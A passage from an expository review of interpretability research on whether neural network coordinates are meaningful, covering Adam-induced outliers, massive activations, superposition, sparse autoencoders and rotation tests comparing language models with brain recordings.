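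This shows that Adam's solution depends on the axes, but not that Adam creates large values along them. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested that directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Adam needed about 16 times fewer steps, but they continued the gradient descent run until the losses were equal, so the difference isn't due to one model being worse at its task.

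Still, the two algorithms differ in more than their dependence on axes. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, used a more precise control, *OrthoAdam*. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. They compared it with other algorithms on a version of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better, and the two gradient-descent models trained for eight times as long:

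| Training algorithm | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also divides by √v | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam scales steps as Adam does and changes only the axes along which it scales them. The fall from 140.0 to 3.0 is therefore much better evidence that Adam's axes cause the large values than a comparison with gradient descent. Perplexity hardly changed, so this model did not need the large values. However, *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of their whole weight space, so the original axes may help Adam in other ways.

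### Adam is not the only cause

All the models in the table above had a single gain per normalisation layer and a modified form of attention. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own gain again, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3.0 to 380.9. This is consistent with both the finding that LayerNorm is not the cause and the proof that weights can absorb the gains. Elhage and colleagues showed only that the large values can arise without separate gains when Adam can still single out coordinates. Absorbing the gains after training leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but during training each gain is still a separate number tied to one coordinate.

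Attention matters too. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the usual *softmax* formula makes the weights add up to one. A head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token, which then acts as an *attention sink*. Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so all the weights can be near zero. In longer training runs of the same size of model, they measured kurtosis separately for the first token:

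| Softmax | Training algorithm | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Modified | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Changing the axes of the training algorithm removed most of the effect on later tokens but, with ordinary softmax, little of the effect on the first token. Softmax can explain why the first token gets an unusually large vector, but not why that vector lies along a few coordinates, because rotating the residual stream leaves the attention scores unchanged. Something else in these models or their training must align the vector with those coordinates.

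Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They used Muon, a training algorithm that treats each table of weights as a whole and doesn't depend on the axes. Their models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1818.56 |
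| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings | 1575.12 |
| Muon for everything | 361.35 |
| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings, with two changes to the model | 0.04 |

The two changes were a single gain per normalisation layer and a learned matrix between the embeddings and the rest of the model. The matrix lets the stream use different axes from the embeddings. The last model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, and the first averaged 41.5. Using Adam for only the embeddings is therefore enough to keep the kurtosis high unless the model can spread the large values out.

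### A few enormous coordinates

Some residual values are far larger than Dettmers's outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a few that were up to 100,000 times larger than others and barely changed with the input. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these *massive activations* occur on only a few tokens, and the affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions. One or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones, add them to the residual stream, and late blocks cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds them, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

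Massive activations seem to have a use. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that they act as constant bias terms in attention, and that models given explicit attention biases don't develop them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate, protected channel for producing their answer. A massive activation reappeared inside that channel, and a sparsity penalty made it stronger. Attention can't fully explain massive activations, though, because *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also finds them in an image network, ResNet18, and in a plain MLP with residual connections.

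A large vector can be useful without lying along a coordinate axis. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, examined one proposed use, shrinking the gradients that accumulate at an attention sink. They deleted large coordinates one at a time and found that gradient size depended on the length of the token's vector, not on any particular coordinate. Rotation doesn't change length, so a vector of the same length spread over all the coordinates would shrink the gradients equally well. Park and colleagues' model without outliers still had attention sinks, and it spread the relevant values over many coordinates.

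Adam may also help make these values large. McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients were much too weak to maintain the large coordinates against weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The gradients were strong enough once Adam had divided them by √v, which magnifies small but persistent gradients. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) likewise finds that replacing Adam with gradient descent removes the unusually long vectors in a small transformer. Adam can therefore contribute both to the length of these vectors and to their alignment with the axes, but only the alignment depends on which coordinates Adam uses.

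Which coordinates become massive is largely a matter of chance. In three copies of the model Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds, McClendon and colleagues found these three largest coordinates at the sink token:

| Copy | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

In the default copy, the three coordinates were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Every copy has coordinates with huge values at the sink token and ordinary values elsewhere, and only their positions in the vector differ. A test that matches coordinates by their responses could therefore pair them up across models.

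Even so, such a recurring coordinate reveals little about the text, because its value is nearly constant where it is large. It therefore mostly separates a few special tokens from the rest. Other outliers may be more informative. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that some outliers in the last layer help to predict frequent tokens.

Massive activations and other outliers can cause very high kurtosis on their own, so we can't use kurtosis to determine whether the remaining thousand or more coordinates are special. Adam sets separate step sizes for the weights attached to those coordinates too, and could align features with them without making any value unusually large. To test this, researchers have to leave out the outliers and compare the remaining coordinates with random mixtures of those same coordinates.

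## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP gives the layer a privileged basis, with one axis per neuron, but the layer may represent many more properties of the text than it has neurons. A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are coordinates by letting their directions overlap. According to Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis encourages features to align with individual neurons, while superposition pushes them out of alignment.

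### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy model compresses a list x of n features into m hidden coordinates, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuilds the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

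where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the model does roughly what principal components do, keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. Its loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length one. The second grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular, because one feature then appears in the reconstruction of the other. Elhage and colleagues call this *interference*. In the linear model, it always increases the second sum by at least as much as an extra feature reduces the first.

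ReLU reduces interference between features that share a coordinate because it sets negative outputs to zero. Suppose two features share one coordinate and point in opposite directions, so W = (1, −1). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and ReLU turns (0.8, −0.8) into (0.8, 0), which matches the input exactly. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features.

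Sharing a coordinate therefore reduces error if the features rarely occur together. If the two are equally important and each is active with probability p, sharing gives an average error of p²/3. Giving the coordinate to one feature and always guessing the mean of the other gives p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it.

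With five features of unequal importance and two coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found three arrangements:

| How often each feature is zero | What the trained model does |
|---|---|
| Never | Represents the two most important features at right angles and drops three |
| 80% of the time | Represents four features as two opposite pairs and drops one |
| 90% of the time | Represents all five, as a pentagon |

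In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length one and only feature 1 is active, at full strength, then Wᵀh is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU removes the negative entries. A bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive entries but also lowers the first entry to 0.69. Longer directions can correct this, but only for one level of activity.

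The arrangement fails when features that are not neighbours occur together. Features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same hidden activity as feature 2 alone at 0.62, so no decoder can tell them apart. If each feature is zero 90% of the time, though, two or more are active on only 8% of inputs.

No rotation can give each feature in the pentagon its own axis, because there are five directions and only two axes. If one axis is placed along feature 1, the coordinate on that axis still depends on the other four features. The toy model's hidden layer has no elementwise nonlinearity, so the pentagon can sit at any angle, but the angles between its five directions are fixed. The directions can therefore have meanings even though the coordinates are arbitrary.

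The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

The toy model shows that networks can store features this way, but Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse by design and say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports both superposition and neurons with a single meaning in trained language models. Polysemantic units alone do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with no more features than units may still place the features at an angle to the units. The four points A to D after their 45-degree turn are an example, and a rotation would be enough to separate their features again.

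### A larger set of axes

Varimax and the standard form of independent component analysis return at most as many axes as the data have coordinates. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead learns a *dictionary* of many more directions, often 32 or 64 times as many. For an activity vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training minimises, over many tokens,

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

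The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty because no fᵢ is negative. Each column of W_dec is a learned direction. The entries of f, called *latents*, are the new coordinates. The objective is nearly the same as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but the encoder computes the latents in one step instead of searching for the best ones for each x. The columns of W_dec must have a fixed length; otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the latents smaller.

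With more directions than dimensions, reconstruction alone doesn't determine the latents. In the pentagon, direction 1 at strength 1 is the same vector as the sum of directions 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. The L1 penalty is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so the penalty favours the single feature.

The penalty also makes active latents too small. If the right value is a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2. It can also favour combinations over simpler parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one. If the colour and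 shape directions are perpendicular, using one latent instead of two cuts the penalty by 29% without adding any information.

Newer types of SAE replace the L1 penalty:

- *TopK* keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- *BatchTopK* keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. After training, it uses a fixed threshold.
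- *JumpReLU* sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and penalises the number of non-zero latents, not their size.

These types of sparse autoencoder do not directly push active latents toward smaller values, but one combined latent still uses less of the sparsity allowance than two separate ones.

### The first dictionaries from language models

In 2023 two groups applied SAEs to small language models to find the directions that superposition would hide from anyone looking at single neurons. One was Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and the other was Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. The results from this work included features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

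In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. For a day, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge's direction added to its activity at every word, and the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge. This is better evidence for a label than a list of top-scoring texts, because changing the activity had the effect the label implied. The experiment doesn't show whether a second SAE would have found the same direction.

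### Training the autoencoder again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

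Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, a typical one had no counterpart for about 35% of its latents in any of the other eight.

The shared latents are not due to chance, since even the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But this test is easier than the one Gurnee and colleagues applied to GPT-2's neurons, because both SAEs describe the activity of the same network.

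Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to accurately predict where it would be active. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a clear description doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run. An SAE can also miss interpretable features that another run would find.

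The overlap depends on the training settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured the effect of training time with a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9. With 16,384 latents, overlap rose during training and reached 20% after 200 million activity vectors. With 2,048 latents, it was 31% after 101 million. It was below 0.4% for both sizes when the SAEs were trained repeatedly on a sample of 12,288 vectors. Low overlap can therefore partly reflect short training or too little data, and figures from different studies are not comparable unless training length and amount of data match.

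SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different latents that span a similar subspace. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 such SAEs. Unstable latents in one SAE rarely had counterparts in another, but their main directions of variation also accounted well for the other SAE's unstable latents. Li and colleagues suggested something similar for vision units in 2015. In such a subspace the SAE's axes are partly arbitrary, much like two INDSCAL axes that everyone weights in the same proportion.

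Two latents with closely matching directions may still do different things in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also checking whether removing each one changes the output in the same way. In the image network DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether larger SAEs only describe the same features as smaller ones in more detail. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and copied latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A copied latent that reduces the reconstruction error adds information the smaller SAE was missing, while one that increases the error overlaps with what the smaller SAE already represents.

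Latents whose closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this cut-off when compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Other latents were narrower versions of existing ones, and some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

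Leask and colleagues took such combinations apart by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and used about four per direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

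The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts do not fully replace the originals. But the parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activity, so they are not just a by-product of the second SAE. A single latent in a large dictionary can thus correspond to several in a small one, so the number of axes is partly the researcher's choice, as it was for object similarity.

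### Random networks and random directions

A more basic worry is that SAEs might find interpretable features in anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to judge which marked words in new examples activated the latent.

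The scores were similar for trained and random weights, especially in the larger models. They fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so they do measure something. If each word keeps the same vector, a random network still receives sparse input, because each word is rare, and it may preserve much of that sparsity. An SAE can then find a latent for a particular word, which is easy to describe but doesn't show what the network has learned.

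Latents in random networks usually responded to one or a few distinct tokens, while those in trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The result therefore undermines the description score as evidence of learned features, but it doesn't show that the features of a trained network are meaningless.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. A third froze the encoder. The baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs:

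| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline with movable directions is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting value. That is far above chance in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models tested. Even so, these measures can't show that an SAE has found the right directions.

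Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known feature directions. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made an average of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the three other types 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

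### Asking people to compare units with dictionary elements

People may find learned directions easier to understand than units, even if the directions are partly arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared the two in a language model, but a single author did all the rating. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on vision networks with 481 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit or a learned direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images. Participants picked the new image that belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

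In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer from the kind of object alone, for instance if all the strong images showed fish and all the others showed dogs. The later experiments reduced this problem by drawing the contrasting images from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Network | Correct for units | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
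| 2, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with learned directions than with units each time, and their performance on the directions improved in deeper layers. The directions also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the units did, so people were recognising patterns that the networks used.

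These directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, not an SAE. For each unit, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most strongly, found ten directions in the layer's activity on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This allows a close comparison with the unit, but it favours directions that capture a pattern common to many of the images. The experiments also tested only strongly activating images and didn't include random directions. They support the view that nameable patterns are easier to find in learned directions than in units, but they can't show whether units are better than random directions or whether another run would find the same dictionary.

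Colin and colleagues also measured how concentrated each learned direction was on a single unit, on a scale from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all units to 1 for a direction along one unit. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction spread evenly over about 195 of them would score 0.40. Colin and colleagues take ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition, but a layer with no more features than units would also score low if its features did not line up with individual units.

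### When a sparse code is unique

Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that a network trained to classify its inputs must represent the hidden variables behind them in a recoverable form if the network has enough units. The part of its activity that affects the classification is then a set of weighted sums of those variables. With too few units, the best representation is generally nonlinear and this guarantee no longer holds.

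Two further results determine the axes. The first, by Zhou and Klindt, concerns single units. They assume that there are exactly as many units as variables, that activity is never negative and that training favours low activity. They also assume that the variables are non-negative and have exponential distributions whose rates depend on the class. In the best network, each variable then has its own unit. In simulations, networks with a ReLU output moved towards this arrangement, while networks without one recovered the variables only as mixtures. The theorem could explain why some units have a single meaning, but its assumptions rule out superposition.

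The other result allows more variables than dimensions, as long as at most k are active at once. It uses the *spark* of the table of directions, which is the smallest number of columns in which one is a weighted sum of the others (one more than Kruskal's k-rank). If the spark is greater than 2k, the activity determines the variables. Suppose two different lists of variables, each with at most k non-zero entries, produced the same activity. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and produce no activity, so some set of 2k or fewer columns would include one that is a weighted sum of the others. This is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k.

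In the pentagon, any two directions are independent but any three are not, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. This is why features 1 and 3 together could be mistaken for feature 2. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the spark of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions is 101, so the guarantee covers up to 50 active features. An ambiguous code therefore does not explain why three types of SAE failed there. The theorem guarantees a unique code once the directions are known, but an SAE also has to learn the directions, and it can learn different ones.

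The SAE's one-step encoder may be another weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) compares how many dimensions different methods need to read out d features when k are active at once. For a single linear map, the number grows roughly as k², while a search for the sparsest code needs only about k log(d/k). An SAE applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinearity, so the guarantee for the search does not automatically apply to it.

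Anthropic was still developing new kinds of SAE in June 2026 (*Circuits Updates*, 2026), but it had also introduced a method that translates a model's activity directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents this text as easier to read than SAE output. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks to practical safety research that it can test on today's models.

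## Rotation tests across networks and brains, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can test whether a network's own axes are meaningful without identifying what its units respond to. They look for units in another network, or small patches of a brain, that respond to the same stimuli in the same way. Two systems that represent similar things will agree somewhat even if their axes are arbitrary, so researchers compare agreement on the original axes with agreement after random rotations. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar baseline for GPT-2's neurons.

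### Matching units and turning the axes

The test needs two tables with the same stimuli in their rows: a source X, whose axes will turn, and a target Y, which stays fixed. For language models, de Varda and colleagues used these steps:

1. Split the stimuli into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. On the training stimuli, pair each target unit with the source unit whose responses correlate with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. Several target units may share a partner.
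3. On the test stimuli, calculate the correlation for each pair, reversing its sign if the pair correlated negatively in training. The score is the average over all target units.
4. Draw a random rotation Q, replace X with XQ^α for α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and repeat steps 2 and 3 each time.
5. Do this for ten random rotations and average the scores.
6. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score on the training and validation stimuli, and score it on the test stimuli.

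A rotation in many dimensions turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α turns each plane by the fraction α of its angle. The matching must be redone after each rotation so that the rotated units have the same chance of a good match as the original units. New stimuli are needed because the highest of several hundred correlations is partly due to chance.

Suppose the source and the target both describe the four animals A to D by size and ferocity. If their axes agree, each target column matches a source column exactly and the score is 1. Rotating the source by 45 degrees lowers the score to 0.71, and the average over all angles is 0.90. A source whose axes started 10 degrees away from the target's would score 0.98, which is above the average but below the maximum. De Varda and colleagues call axes like these *partially canonical*.

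Step 6 uses gradient descent starting from the native axes, so it may miss the best rotation and give a ceiling that is too low. The comparison between native and random axes doesn't depend on that ceiling.

### Soft matching

Pairing every unit with its best partner favours wide layers, which offer more partners to choose from. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with three small networks. X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X correlates with any unit in Y. Z has six units, which are copies of those in X and Y. Matching either X or Y to Z therefore gives a perfect score.

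Their alternative gives each unit a limited amount of matching to share out. With Nₓ units in X and Nᵧ in Y, every unit in X has 1/Nₓ to give and every unit in Y must receive 1/Nᵧ. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i gives to unit j, and rᵢⱼ is their correlation, the score is the largest possible value of

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

In the example, each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The X unit's remaining 1/6 must go to a unit it does not correlate with. The score is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 because X covers only half of Z.

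The *soft-matching distance* is the square root of the smallest value of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|², where xᵢ and yⱼ are the columns of the two tables. If the columns have mean zero and length one, the same P solves both problems. For two layers of equal width, the best solution pairs the units one to one. The distance doesn't depend on the order of the units, but rotating their axes changes it.

De Varda and colleagues kept the simpler best-partner score. This is harmless when they compare native with rotated axes, because rotation doesn't change a layer's width, but it makes their absolute scores harder to compare across models of different widths.

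### Vision networks and sensory cortex

Khosla and Williams ran the rotation test on convolutional networks that classify small photographs. They compared networks with different random starting points, different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and different training datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In each case the soft-matching score fell as α increased, in both an early and a late layer. Li and colleagues lacked this control when they matched units between AlexNets in 2015. Many of those units had no close counterpart, but units can still match better than rotated ones do.

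Khosla and colleagues extended the work to brains and to hearing in a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* study. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in that study came much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. Khosla and colleagues also report that the native axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and generalise better under biologically realistic constraints. These advantages could explain why a brain would favour such axes, but finding them doesn't show that they caused the axes to form.

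Shah and Khosla (2025) measured agreement between people in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*. They used MRI recordings from four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. They predicted the response of each *voxel* (a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons) in one person's visual cortex from matched voxels in another's. On photographs left out of the matching, the predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.20 to 0.24. Shah and Khosla did not repeat this with rotated voxels, so the figures combine agreement on the axes with agreement on the space as a whole.

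The same problem affects Khosla and Williams's comparison of networks with the same kind of brain data. Ordinary linear prediction gave about equal scores to all their networks and brain regions. Soft matching gave convolutional networks higher scores than transformers as models of the ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition, and it matched object-recognition networks to that pathway better than to two others. Shared axes would explain why the two methods disagree, but the disagreement need not come from rotation, because linear prediction can also undo any stretching of the space and soft matching cannot.

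A network's accuracy might depend on its axes too. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra objective. Half had to match the units of a reference network in one layer as closely as possible, and the other half as poorly as possible. The networks with matching units were more accurate for every layer tested, and the difference was larger when the layer was deeper.

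Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that good axes help a network with nonlinear units. However, soft matching depends on the whole space as well as the axes. The second group may have done worse because its objective pushed it away from a good representation, while the first group had a trained network to copy. A better control would train networks to match a rotated copy of the reference layer, which has the same distances but different axes.

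### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues tested the residual stream, where the architecture does not favour any coordinate. They used four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. Mamba is not a transformer, so including it tests whether the result depends on attention.

De Varda and colleagues averaged the activity over each sentence's tokens. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because the vectors there were often orders of magnitude longer and had inflated the results. This removes most of the massive activations, but other outlier coordinates remain. If a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, they dominate every random mixture, and the rotated units all become similar. De Varda and colleagues also scaled every unit to the same variance, which prevents this if the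 scaling is done before the rotation.

They used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second copy of itself, trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a drop of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The score dropped in all 12 comparisons. The second copy of Pythia had the highest score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others. Sharing an architecture therefore seems to make the spaces more alike without making the axes agree much more.

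A score of 0.25 after rotation is surprisingly high. If Pythia's 768 coordinates were uncorrelated and equally variable, the best-matching unit even in a randomly rotated copy of the same model would correlate with the original at only about 0.12. The score is most likely higher because a few broad properties, such as the topic or length of a sentence, account for much of the variation in every model. Rotation spreads these properties over the new coordinates, which therefore still correlate. Most of the 0.27 thus comes from what the models' spaces have in common, and only 0.02 depends on the axes.

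All 12 comparisons include Pythia-160M, so they are not independent, and a peculiarity of that model could affect every result. In their analysis of training, De Varda and colleagues found a similar gap between pairs of Pythia models of other sizes, which makes this less likely. That analysis did not include other model families.

### Growth during training

For that analysis, they took five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared two copies of each at 29 points in training. Before training, the native advantage averaged 0.003 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end, it had risen to between 0.009 and 0.017, averaging 0.014. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

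In all but the smallest size, the native and rotated scores both peaked within about the first 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered. The gap between them kept growing slowly, so the models' axes continued to become more similar long after their unit-by-unit match had peaked.

### Agreement with the brain

The same 627 sentences came from two brain-imaging experiments. Nine people read them in a scanner, and de Varda and colleagues used voxels from each person's *language network*, the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. They kept the 20% of these voxels with the most reliable responses. They also left whole passages out of the matching, because neighbouring sentences share content.

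Rotating the models lowered the average score from 0.065 to 0.054 (17%) in the experiment with 384 sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27%) in the experiment with 243 sentences. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

The scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. When someone read the same sentences in two sessions, the responses of a selected voxel correlated at only about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. Even a perfect model of the averaged responses would reach a correlation of only about 0.5.

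Including every voxel in the language network gives lower scores and the same order:

| Experiment | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

The native axes are about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one.

For the 243 sentences, the advantage of the native axes becomes marginal if only positive correlations count as matches, as in Khosla and colleagues' version of the method. De Varda and colleagues trace this to the largest GPT-2, whose late layers have units that all vary in the same direction along one shared axis. Those units can match only voxels that vary in that direction, whereas rotated units can match voxels that vary in either direction. Counting negative correlations as well removes this handicap, so it seems fairer.

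A voxel's response mixes the activity of many neurons. The agreement is therefore evidence that language models and small patches of cortex share some axes, but much weaker evidence about single neurons.

### Linguistic features

To test whether the axes are also interpretable, de Varda and colleagues replaced the second system with features that people can name. Three sets of features came from pairs of sentences or words in which one member was correct, and covered the endings of invented words, grammar, and category membership, such as whether a caterpillar is an insect. Two more sets came from people's ratings of 13,372 words, such as how strongly a word relates to taste or how pleasant its meaning is.

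| Feature set | Native score minus rotated score | Models with a native advantage | Score after one rotation fitted to all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
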